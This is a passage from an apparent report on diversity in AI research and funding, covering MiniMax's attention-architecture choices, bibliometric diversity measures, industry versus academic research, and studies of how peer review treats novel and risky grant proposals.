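The Chinese company MiniMax explained in unusual detail why it decided against more efficient forms of attention. A standard transformer uses full attention, in which each word can draw on all the earlier ones, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation this requires. Linear attention reduces that computation by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, much as a recurrent network does, while sparse attention consults only selected parts of the text. MiniMax had mixed linear and full attention in an earlier model, but its M2 model, released in October 2025, used only full attention.

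In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led the model's initial training, gave several reasons for using full attention. Mixed models had matched it in small tests, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team worked on that weakness until the scores seemed equal, but hadn't run the experiments that would show whether other weaknesses remained. Many linear designs also left much of a chip's capacity idle, and they didn't yet work well with the usual methods for serving customers cheaply. Sun thought these engineering problems were solvable. The decision against a mixed model therefore reflected a real weakness in the approach, a poor fit with existing systems and considerable uncertainty.

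According to *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a researcher whose team was betting on mixed models, people online had concluded within days of the firm's decision that efficient attention was dead. The researcher's own first instinct was to believe it. That would have meant mistaking one firm's decision about one product for the judgement of a whole industry. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists mixed models from Nvidia, IBM and the Chinese Kimi and Qwen teams, several of them from 2025. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each layer of full attention, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers public models of this general kind with up to 397 billion parameters.

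MiniMax returned to efficient attention in June 2026, this time using sparse attention. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 109 billion parameters that matched one using a standard form of full attention on their tests. On texts of a million tokens (words or parts of words), it needed about one twenty-eighth as much computation for attention. The company used the method in its M3 model. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible, but still had to write special programs to make it fast. Hooker could fairly cite this choice as an example of her hardware lottery, although linear attention's earlier weakness in reasoning gave MiniMax another reason not to use it.

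Text diffusion departs further from ordinary practice. Most language models write one token after another, while a diffusion model drafts a block of text and then refines the whole block several times. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) named text diffusion as an approach that firms might neglect because it lacked efficient hardware. About a year later, Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental diffusion model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) gives its speed as roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so this version, at least, did not need new hardware.

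Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining an existing model, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. Engineers can convert trained transformers into mixed models in a similar way. When conversion takes so little training, a firm loses little by waiting for someone else to show that an approach works, and society may lose little from the delay. Someone still has to produce the first demonstration, but a modest grant might pay for it. Neglect does more lasting harm to an approach that needs its own chips, software and specialists, because a firm that changed its mind ten years later would have to start almost from scratch.

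## Measurements of diversity in AI research and in funders' portfolios

Measuring whether AI researchers have concentrated on the same approaches should be easier than judging whether firms were right to pass one over, which takes detailed knowledge of the approach. Researchers publish hundreds of thousands of papers that anyone can sort and count. Several groups have tried to measure this concentration, and their results agree less than common claims of a "narrowing" of AI suggest.

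### Scoring a portfolio

Researchers call the three ingredients of diversity variety (the number of approaches), balance (the evenness of their shares) and disparity (how much they differ). The Rao-Stirling index combines all three. To calculate it, take each pair of different approaches, multiply their two shares by the distance between them, and add up the results:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, for all i ≠ j

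Here p is an approach's share of the resources, and d is the distance between two approaches, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The sum counts each pair in both orders. D is the average distance between the approaches funded by two dollars drawn at random from the budget.

A funder that split its budget equally between two similar chatbot designs, at a distance of 0.2, would score 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A funder that put 80% into chatbots and 20% into formal verification, at a distance of 0.9, would score 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.29, making its portfolio nearly three times as diverse despite the less even split.

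That ranking depends on the distances, which have no standard values. With a distance of 0.3 between chatbots and verification, the second funder would score just under 0.10 and come last. Researchers often estimate distance from how rarely two topics appear in the same paper. If people start using language models to write formal proofs, the estimated distance between the two topics shrinks and the index falls, even if the amount of research in each field stays the same.

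Diversity scores can also depend on the database used. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) gives Rao-Stirling scores for two British institutions in each of two journal databases. London Business School's score was almost the same in both, but the University of Sussex's science policy unit scored much higher in the smaller one.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

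Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) made the fullest attempt to apply such measures to AI, in *A narrowing of AI research?*, which they revised until 2022. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, often before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with four categories that AI researchers use and then searched the other categories for the same vocabulary, so their collection includes papers by people in other fields who apply AI methods. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, and the team discarded 193 that were too common or too vague.

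They scored each year's papers on balance alone, on the Rao-Stirling index, and on a measure by the economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores their shares, so a topic with 1% of the papers counts as much as one with 50%. They calculated each measure in three ways.

Measured by balance or by the Rao-Stirling index, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) became popular, and stopped rising from 2017. Most of the rise in Weitzman's measure came earlier, and it then levelled off. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results with a wider definition of AI, with a different topic model, and with an equal number of papers from each year, although diversity fell at the end in some of these versions. They concluded that diversity had stagnated and "perhaps even started to decline".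 The decline is their most tentative finding, so citing the paper as proof of it overstates the result.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals into 150 topics and measured how unequal the topics' shares were. In their data, which end in 2021, inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. So the papers they studied were becoming more concentrated in the same years that those studied by Klinger and colleagues were becoming more diverse.

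Both results could be right, because Zhou and colleagues looked only at specialist AI publications. If deep learning displaced older methods among specialists while people elsewhere applied it to medical scans and epidemics, the field would have become less varied in its methods but more varied in its subjects. Neither team tested this explanation, but it points to a weakness in all such studies, which count topics rather than approaches. A neural network that analyses brain scans and one that selects adverts belong to topics that seldom appear in the same paper, so they add to measured diversity even if they are nearly identical.

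Counting topics can also hide variety. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of the total. But the keyword covers transformers, modernised recurrent networks and text diffusion, which are rival approaches to building a language model. The conferences also grew so fast that the number of papers without the keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025, so an approach could lose much of its share and still gain researchers.

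The best evidence that diversity is still declining covers all of computer science. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabularies of two randomly chosen papers differ. From 2015 to 2025, this difference fell almost linearly in computer science, with the decline slowing slightly after 2021, while it barely changed in physics and mathematics. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

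The growth of AI could produce such a decline even if AI research had stayed equally varied. If AI went from 20% to 50% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. Some of the decline may also come from formatting. In medicine and biology, the same measure seemed to show a steep loss of diversity after 2022, but much of it disappeared once the team removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' roles. The team made this correction only for medicine and biology, although computer science papers have also become more alike in layout.

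All these studies count papers, so a proof technique that took a student one summer has the same weight as a model that cost millions of dollars to train. AI research is probably much more concentrated when measured by money than by number of papers.

Even a clear decline in diversity wouldn't show that the field had become too narrow. When one approach produces strong results, more researchers should move to it, and any diversity index would then fall. Deep learning has produced such results since 2012. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the remaining variety may be inertia, or may come from academics who lack the skills and equipment to use newer methods. Showing that AI research is underdiversified would require comparing the value of one more project in a neglected approach with that of one more in a popular approach, which a diversity index doesn't measure.

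### Firms and universities

Comparing companies with universities avoids some of these problems, because both are working at the same time with the same evidence. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, both from those with at least one author at a company and from the rest. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the three measures. Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising, graphics chips and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They wrote relatively less about health, law, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

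The paper's comparison of individual organisations is weaker. It covers 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, and tests whether companies had narrower interests than other organisations with a similar output. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the calculation, but only 5 of the 18 estimates are statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper's table marks all 18 as significant. Nine of the versions also adjust for each organisation separately, which normally makes it impossible to estimate the effect of a fixed trait such as being a company. Only two of the other nine estimates are significant.

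By the same calculation, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. The margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that funding a famous university doesn't guarantee varied research.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined a decade of papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, one company at a time, and found that the six often concentrated on very different subfields.

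CSET's finding is compatible with lower diversity among companies overall. Six firms that each specialised in a different subfield would look fairly varied as a group, even though each looked narrow, but they could still all avoid the same subjects. CSET found several subjects that none of the six companies seemed to prioritise, including interpretability (explaining how a model arrives at its output), fairness, and learning from only a few examples. Large language models later proved good at learning from a few examples, so mainstream research can sometimes solve a problem that companies had seemed to neglect. Firms in different subfields may also share an approach, as when one uses neural networks to recognise speech and another uses them to recommend products.

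More recently, Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 AI papers with published code and also found that academics covered a wider range of topics than companies in each of four areas of AI. Teams that mixed academics with company researchers resembled company-only teams. Houssard suggests that a single industry author pulls a project towards industry's interests, but companies may also choose to work with academics who already share those interests. Companies used a more diverse set of programming languages than academics did.

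Evidence from outside AI is mixed. *The field factor* (Shokhand, Kaushik and Mukherjee, 2026) analysed 11.1 million papers published between 2000 and 2014 in 1,639 fields of science and engineering. It classed a paper as novel if it cited an unusual combination of journals. In fields where companies published more, papers were more likely to be novel in this sense and combined a broader range of work, but the most distant ideas they combined were closer together. This is only a correlation, and most of the data predate the deep learning boom. If it also holds for AI, companies may encourage many modest departures from earlier work and fewer extreme ones.

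Companies were involved in a minority of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues studied, so any large effect they had on the field would have to come through their influence on others. Papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest. After adjustment for topic, year and number of institutions, company papers still received about twice as many citations. Sixty per cent of company papers also had a university author, and the universities that worked most with companies were among the most cited.

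*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found a similar advantage for industry-funded papers. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers, and they cited newer work.

So academics read what companies publish and often work with them, but this does not show that companies changed what academics chose to study. Klinger and colleagues suggested that later research check whether organisations that cite companies' work or collaborate with them change their focus, and whether researchers change theirs when they move from universities to industry.

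### Researchers who move to industry

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) tracked researchers who left universities for companies and found that their work tended to become less novel and have less impact after the move. The loss of novelty is what we would expect if Acemoglu is right that universities let people with unusual tastes pursue them.

But the researchers most likely to move were young, highly cited and at leading institutions, so selection could explain some of the drop. Companies tend to hire people who have just done something impressive, and few people manage that every year. Suppose a researcher's papers usually score 50 for novelty. One year they score 70, and a company hires her because of them. If her next papers score 50, her score will have fallen by 20 points, but it would have fallen as far if she had stayed at her university.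 A fair test would compare her with a researcher who had an equally good year and remained at a university.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) accounted more carefully for selection in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They used a leading AI conference's acceptance decisions to compare similar authors in data on 150,000 computer scientists. They found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to an academic job. Researchers who moved to top firms then published less, which Miserocchi and colleagues estimate leaves the public with about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year. Because this estimate only counts papers, it can't show whether the work became less novel.

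Another reason for caution is that a company's papers include only the work it allowed its staff to publish. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, companies began to rethink what they shared after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If a company keeps its most original work secret, its researchers' work will look less novel than it is. Secrecy can also make a company's whole portfolio look less or more diverse than it is, because the hidden work might include several unusual approaches or a huge amount of repetitive work on the leading one.

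*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises an analysis of AI conference papers in which those from industry teams were more likely to be disruptive, meaning roughly that later authors cite them in place of the work they built on. This doesn't directly contradict Jurowetzki and colleagues, because a paper can be disruptive without drawing on unusual sources, but it weakens the argument that researchers who join companies stop doing important new work.

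### What funders support

Researchers have published little on how diverse the AI projects funded by government agencies and foundations are. The closest evidence comes from *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, a working paper by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues that uses patent data. It counts a patent as novel if nobody filed a very similar one in the same year. US law requires inventors to disclose government support, so Liu and colleagues could compare government-funded AI patents with the rest.

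Between 2011 and 2019, roughly 28% of all the patents were novel, and government-funded patents were about 18 percentage points more likely than others to be novel. They were also more likely to be cited at least once, but less likely to be among the most cited 1%. The government seems to have supported unusual but fairly safe projects, which fits the distinction between novelty and risk. However, much public research money goes to universities, whose staff might patent unusual inventions whoever paid for the work, so the comparison can't show that officials picked projects differently from firms.

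Liu and colleagues also studied what inventors in 42 countries did after their countries adopted national AI policies. The novel share of their patents rose by 2.8 percentage points relative to that of inventors elsewhere. Support for universities, research institutes and individual researchers was associated with this increase, while support for firms was associated with less novelty. The average inventor also worked in about 5% fewer areas of AI. These figures don't show whether countries' portfolios became more or less diverse, because that depends on whether their inventors chose different specialities.

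Across science as a whole, funding tends to go to topics that already attract attention. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, divided 58 million documents into 91,726 topics and matched $203 billion of project funding to them. A topic's prominence, which they scored from its visibility and momentum, explained more than a third of the differences in funding between topics. Prominent topics also received far more money per researcher. Some of this correlation may arise because funding makes topics prominent, rather than because funders choose prominent topics.

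*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) tested whether eight European and American funders had backed biomedical topics that later took off. For each funder, Gracia took the 20 topics named in the most grants and checked whether the yearly number of papers on each at least tripled within three years and reached 100. Depending on the funder, between 21% and 36% of the choices passed, compared with an expected 22% for random picks from a pool of candidate topics.

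Gracia works for the company that developed a competing method, which scored 71%. The matching relied on exact names, which may have lowered the grants' score. The test is also a poor fit for a funder of neglected approaches, because a topic that is about to triple in size may not need the money, and one that stays small may be either a bad idea or what the funder was looking for.

For outside funding of AI, the more useful measurement would be how much a funder adds to the diversity of the whole field, which can be very different from the diversity of the funder's own portfolio. Suppose firms spend 98 units on chatbots and 2 on formal verification. If the distance between the two approaches is again 0.9, the field has a Rao-Stirling score of 0.035. A foundation with 4 units could split them equally between the two approaches or put them all into verification.

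| How the foundation spends 4 units | Foundation's own score | Score of the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on chatbots, 2 on verification | 0.45 | 0.067 |
| 4 on verification | 0 | 0.098 |

The foundation that funds only one approach adds more to the field's diversity, provided that firms don't respond by cutting their own work on verification. To calculate such scores for real funders, someone would have to sort grants and company projects into the same categories of approach and know how much companies spend on each, which companies rarely publish.

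## Experiments and grant records on peer review's treatment of novelty and risk

Science agencies choose most of their projects by peer review. If reviewers mark down proposals that depart from current practice, a government that sets out to fund what firms neglect could still end up with much the same portfolio as industry. Scientists have long complained that reviewers do this, and over the past fifteen years economists have tested the complaint with experiments and grant records, mostly from medicine.

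The complaint conflates a project's novelty, which is how far it departs from earlier work, with its risk, which is the uncertainty about whether it will succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, illustrate the difference with stomach ulcers. In 1984, two researchers attributed ulcers to a bacterium, contradicting decades of medical opinion. The idea was very novel, but testing it was straightforward. They looked for the bacterium in patients, and one of them swallowed some and developed an inflamed stomach. A project can also be risky without being novel, such as a fifth attempt at a problem that four good teams have failed to solve.

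### A randomised experiment at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run within a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition, for research on hormone-related disease, drew 150 short proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what other evaluators thought of it.

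To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard index of medical research. The team then checked whether each pair of terms in a proposal had appeared together in any of some 21 million published papers. "Diabetes" and "insulin", for example, would be a very old pair. Proposals with a larger share of new pairs counted as more novel.

Among otherwise similar proposals, the most novel scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a large gap that slightly exceeds the standard deviation of all scores (2.6). The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised scores.

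The estimate is less solid than one from a full experiment, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They therefore had to adjust for differences in topic, length and the author's record, and they had the necessary information for only 689 of the scores, covering at most 72 proposals. Without any adjustment, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They trust the adjusted figure because it hardly changed when they added more controls, and they may be right that evaluators treat a novel proposal worse than an otherwise identical conventional one. But agencies rank proposals by their actual scores, and the novel proposals' actual scores were only slightly lower.

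The results on evaluators' expertise are firmer, because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators who had published on the disease area gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who hadn't. A finer measure compared each evaluator's papers with the proposal, and on it the closest experts scored proposals about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. They found no sign that experts were protecting their own interests or were especially hard on novel proposals. But the choice of evaluator greatly affected the rankings. Using only the closest expert's score would have moved each proposal an average of 32 places out of 150.

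### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 cycles of the US National Institutes of Health's standard research grant from 1980 to 2015. At the end of a cycle, a researcher can apply to renew the grant, and a panel judges the application partly on results so far. About 45% of the cycles led to a renewal.

Researchers looked for four signs of risk taking in the papers each grant produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

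| Sign of risk taking | What counts as risky | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most cited and least cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Later authors cite a paper from the grant but not the work it built on | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the researcher | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other funded researcher in the area was proposing to study | 4.0 |

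The largest of these gaps is roughly a quarter fewer renewals. The figures adjust for the researcher's age, earlier citations and funding, among other factors. The penalty stayed about the same size throughout the period. Researchers who changed direction did worse even when they had announced the change in their original proposal and a panel had approved it.

More novel grants, meaning those whose papers used more newly introduced combinations of terms, had higher renewal rates. The increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that a cautious agency still has a duty to pursue new ideas and may meet it by favouring projects that look innovative but are fairly safe. The government-funded AI patents in Liu and colleagues' data fit the same pattern.

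The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the medical school experiment. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had ever published, in proposals that had no results yet. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted combinations that had first appeared within the past three years, so a topic that became fashionable two years earlier would still count as novel. Reviewers could like recent topics and still dislike unprecedented ones. Even that may be too simple. Franzoni and Veugelers's (2025) review, *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, describes another study of the same agency, which found that the agency preferred ideas seven to ten years old to both older and newer ones.

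Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred risk from results because they had no access to the renewal proposals. A grant that produced one celebrated paper and one that nobody cited may have funded a bold project or an uneven researcher. Some researchers also never applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty is larger than their estimate because the data exclude grants that produced no papers and all proposals that panels turned down the first time. They describe the results as strong correlations and don't claim to have shown causation.

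### Funders that asked for bold research

The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research, so a penalty for unusual work is harder to excuse there. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, examined ERC applicants' earlier publications. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no previous paper had cited together. Applicants with a history of highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant, even if they also had excellent publication records. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, unless they worked at a leading institution. Panels may accept unusual work more readily from people and institutions they already trust.

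The study measures the novelty of applicants' past work, but a researcher with an adventurous record can still submit a conventional proposal. It also does not measure risk. The working-paper version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), used novelty as a proxy for risk, but the published title replaces "risky" with "novel".

Veugelers and colleagues also followed applicants after the decision. Early-career researchers who won later did more highly novel work than those who lost, partly because the losers did less of it. Franzoni and Veugelers report that these losers had reached the second stage of the competition and could still apply again. The researchers cautiously concluded that rejected applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded. Losing a large grant could also lead someone to choose safer work because it is cheaper. Either way, a panel's decisions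 would affect research that it never reviews, and a funder that examined only its own files would miss this.

Researchers may also hold back ideas before they apply. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey by Fast Grants, an emergency fund for Covid-19 research, in which 78% of the scientists it supported said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. These scientists had chosen to apply to an unconventional funder, so they may be more frustrated than most researchers.

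A working paper by Feliciani and colleagues (2026), summarised by Franzoni and Veugelers, examined ten years of funding decisions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. The foundation's reviewers first score proposals independently, and a panel then meets to recommend winners. Reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the meetings, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones in the same competition with the same budget and average score.

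The average success rate was 21.4%, so this is a relative loss of 7–9%. Of 1,000 novel proposals, the panels would fund about 195 to 199, compared with 214 at the average rate. The panels may have had good reasons, since discussion can uncover flaws that the scores don't reflect. But if the penalty is a mistake, the foundation could presumably correct much of it by changing how it runs its meetings, without finding different reviewers.

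### Averages, disagreement and discussion

The National Institutes of Health averages a panel's scores, then funds proposals in order of score until the money runs out. Officials depart from that order only about 5% of the time. Because an average doesn't show how much reviewers disagree, a proposal that everyone finds quite good can beat one that half the panel loves and the rest dislike.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked scientists whether they would choose projects this way. In an online experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants ranked sets of four proposals. The proposals had real titles and abstracts but invented scores from 30 reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 9. The experiment varied both the mean score and the variance, the average squared distance from that mean.

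The scientists cared most about the average score, but they also liked disagreement and would accept an average 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance. For example, if one project averages 6.5 with a variance of 2.3 and another averages 6.3 with a variance of 9.5 (with 9 as the best score), the agency's rule ranks the first project higher. The scientists would choose the second, because adding 0.1 points per unit of variance gives it 7.25, compared with 6.73 for the first.

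Experts in a proposal's subject favored disagreement among reviewers more than other scientists did, and scientists furthest from the subject gave it almost no weight. Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores. Using the average scientist's preferences changed about 5% of funding decisions, and using the experts' preferences changed about 10%.

This doesn't show that disputed projects turn out better. Only 9% of the scientists the team contacted completed the study's two experiments, and nobody had to defend a choice to colleagues or Congress. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of novelty. Franzoni and Veugelers expect unusual proposals to divide reviewers, but Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel proposals varied no more than scores for the rest. If that is typical, giving weight to disagreement would help controversial projects but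 do little for novel ones.

The panel meeting may matter more than how the agency combines scores. Oxley (2025), in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, observed 75 panels at five Nordic and other European funders and interviewed 82 of their members. Panel members tended to look for faults before potential, and discussion made them even more cautious. Some funders' instructions encouraged this by defining a top-scoring proposal as one without faults. When few proposals could be funded, panel members came to see their job as finding reasons to reject.

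The scientists in Carson and colleagues' study worked alone and saw only numerical scores. They gave good and bad reviews about equal weight, so replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a proposal about as much as the best possible score helped it. In *Peer review* (2022), an experiment in which reviewers read mock written comments, a proposal's risks predicted their scores more strongly than its strengths did. A specific objection may be more persuasive than a low number, and in a meeting everyone can hear it.

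In a second experiment by Carson and colleagues, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project on which reviewers disagreed. When they could add a fifth project instead, they did not particularly favor disputed ones. Budget cuts may therefore make a portfolio more cautious, and a later increase of the same size may not reverse the effect.

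### Scores, feasibility and judging projects one at a time

Many funders ask reviewers for a single score that covers both how valuable a result would be and how likely it is. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that a single score hides the information a funder seeking breakthroughs needs. Suppose project A has a 5% chance of producing something worth 1,000, and B has an 80% chance of producing something worth 10. On average, A is worth 50 and B is worth 8.

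Now suppose a reviewer must score A and B out of 10. She rates the value of A's result at 10 and that of B's at 5. If she then multiplies each rating by the chance of success, A gets 0.5 and B gets 4. A loses although it is worth six times as much, because the scale is too short to represent a result worth 1,000. If she reported value and probability separately, and the value scale went high enough, the funder could see that A was unlikely to succeed but worth considering. Separate scores matter more because reviewers have trouble estimating the average value directly. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, and that difference would cut A's average value from 50 to 10.

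Reviewers also weigh feasibility heavily. In work that Franzoni and Veugelers cite, scores for a proposal's methods counted about twice as much towards the overall judgement as scores for its potential impact. Panel members who worry that weak results will endanger a programme's future may ask for preliminary findings, which requires applicants to remove some of the risk before they are funded. Overwork also encourages shortcuts. A panel member for the ERC's early-career grants looks at more than 100 proposals in each round. The quickest way to sort them is by the applicant's citations, but highly novel papers take longer to collect citations and tend to appear in less prestigious journals.

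Finally, panels usually judge proposals one at a time. A project with a 10% chance of success looks like a probable failure on its own, but a funder that backs 20 such projects has an 88% chance of at least one success if their outcomes are independent. Judging proposals separately can also leave a portfolio underdiversified, even when reviewers have no prejudice. A panel may approve ten sound proposals for improving chatbots without anyone asking what the tenth adds to the other nine.

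Franzoni and Veugelers note that considering the whole portfolio has its own difficulties. The funder might have to reject a better proposal because it had already funded several like it, which applicants would find unfair. It would also need to know which projects are likely to fail together, since funding twenty projects that all depend on the same doubtful assumption does little to spread the risk.

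### Whether some penalty is justified

A funder with hundreds of projects can absorb failures that would end a researcher's career, so risk alone is a poor reason to turn a project down. Reviewers' caution is easier to defend if unusual projects produce less value on average, which Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas, in which case a funder should restrain them somewhat.

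Franzoni and Veugelers review studies of published work, which give this defence some support. Papers on previously unexplored relationships between chemicals were more likely to have a high impact, but they failed so often that researchers could expect more reward from a safer path. Researchers' impact also fell steeply as they moved further from their earlier work. The most cited papers tended to be largely conventional, with a small unusual element. But papers that were the first to cite a particular combination of journals received more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. Citations are a rough guide to social value, and the studies define "unusual" differently.

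Average scores seem to carry some information about quality. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), ranking proposals by average score was better than a lottery at identifying work that later attracted scholarly attention. Once the average was known, the highest single score gave no clear further help in identifying such work. The comparison covers only two years, which may be too short to judge novel work.

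Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that the penalty is larger than it should be. They reasoned that a sensible funder would tolerate risk most where it knows least, because it would learn more from an experiment in an unfamiliar area. But they found that penalties for most kinds of risk were larger in more novel areas and for researchers new to the agency. In the most novel areas, the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out.

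They also examined the outcomes of the risky grants that panels renewed. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects they renew should achieve more than the other renewed projects. Papers from the riskier renewed grants did receive more patent citations on all four measures, although the result for extreme outcomes reversed after adjustment for the earlier grant's productivity.

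This second test has a weakness, because renewed risky grants could do better even if panels held every project to the same standard. Suppose safe grants are worth either 4 or 6 and risky ones either 0 or 10, and a panel can tell what each grant is worth and renews everything worth more than 5. The renewed safe grants are worth 6 and the renewed risky ones 10, though the panel applied the same cutoff to both. A better test would compare only the grants that barely won renewal, but that would require scores the agency doesn't release.

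It is therefore plausible but unproven that reviewers are too cautious. The penalties are also moderate. A loss of 7–25% of the expected grants would still leave a peer-reviewed portfolio far more open to unusual work than an industry that spends almost nothing on it. Peer review may have a larger effect on what researchers propose, but that is much harder to measure.

### What this suggests for AI proposals

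None of these studies examines AI proposals separately. The ERC funds computer science, but the estimated penalty is an average across all its fields. Two of the studies that Franzoni and Veugelers cite are among the closest to AI. In one, teams that crossed disciplines were less likely to win grants from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council but tended to be more successful when they did, which could mean that they faced a higher standard. In the other, an experiment based on a NASA robotics challenge, expert evaluators heavily emphasized feasibility.

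Companies' own review panels may have similar preferences. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues found that, inside a large professional service firm, research projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they requested. Boudreau and colleagues found a similar pattern at the medical school. If AI firms and science agencies both prefer moderate departures from current practice, peer-reviewed funding will do little to support the approaches furthest from it.

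However, neglected approaches in AI are often old. Researchers have worked on formal verification and recurrent networks for decades, so a proposal on either could consist entirely of familiar terms. It would escape a penalty for novelty, but reviewers might mark it down as out of date. Of the four measures in Azoulay and Greenblatt's study, the closest to neglect is standing out from other funded researchers. It had the smallest penalty, at 4.0 points, but that figure covers only researchers whom one panel had already chosen to fund.

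The medical school's results on expertise might even favour neglected approaches. Reviewers from outside a proposal's specialty gave higher scores in that experiment, and an approach with few specialists will often go to such reviewers. But those evaluators were colleagues at one institution reading anonymous proposals, and AI researchers who have built careers on neural networks may be less generous to an approach they believe neural networks have already beaten.

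The emphasis on feasibility could be a particular problem in AI because small experiments can understate an approach's benefits, as they would have for the transformer. Reviewers who ask for convincing preliminary results may therefore reject an approach whose benefits appear only with more computing power than the applicant can afford. But asking for those results may still be reasonable, since many approaches that do poorly in small tests also do poorly in large ones.

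## Comparisons of funding designs meant to back unusual projects

Funders who think review panels are too cautious have let one official choose projects, given researchers several years of money with few conditions, drawn lots among good proposals, or let a single panellist overrule the others. Agencies keep scores for everyone who applied, so it is fairly easy to learn whether a design changed which projects were chosen. Learning whether the results improved is much harder, because agencies usually track only the projects they funded.

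### How an ARPA-style programme works

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the ARPA model, which gives programme directors considerable power, suits research with a practical mission in young technologies. ARPA-E, the US energy department's version, has operated since 2009. Its directors join for three years, which the agency can extend. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) point out in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that someone who will soon leave has no career reason to build up a record of safe choices. Each director starts by setting a technical goal. In 2010, the goal of a programme called BEEST was to develop electric-car batteries that would store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800–1,200.

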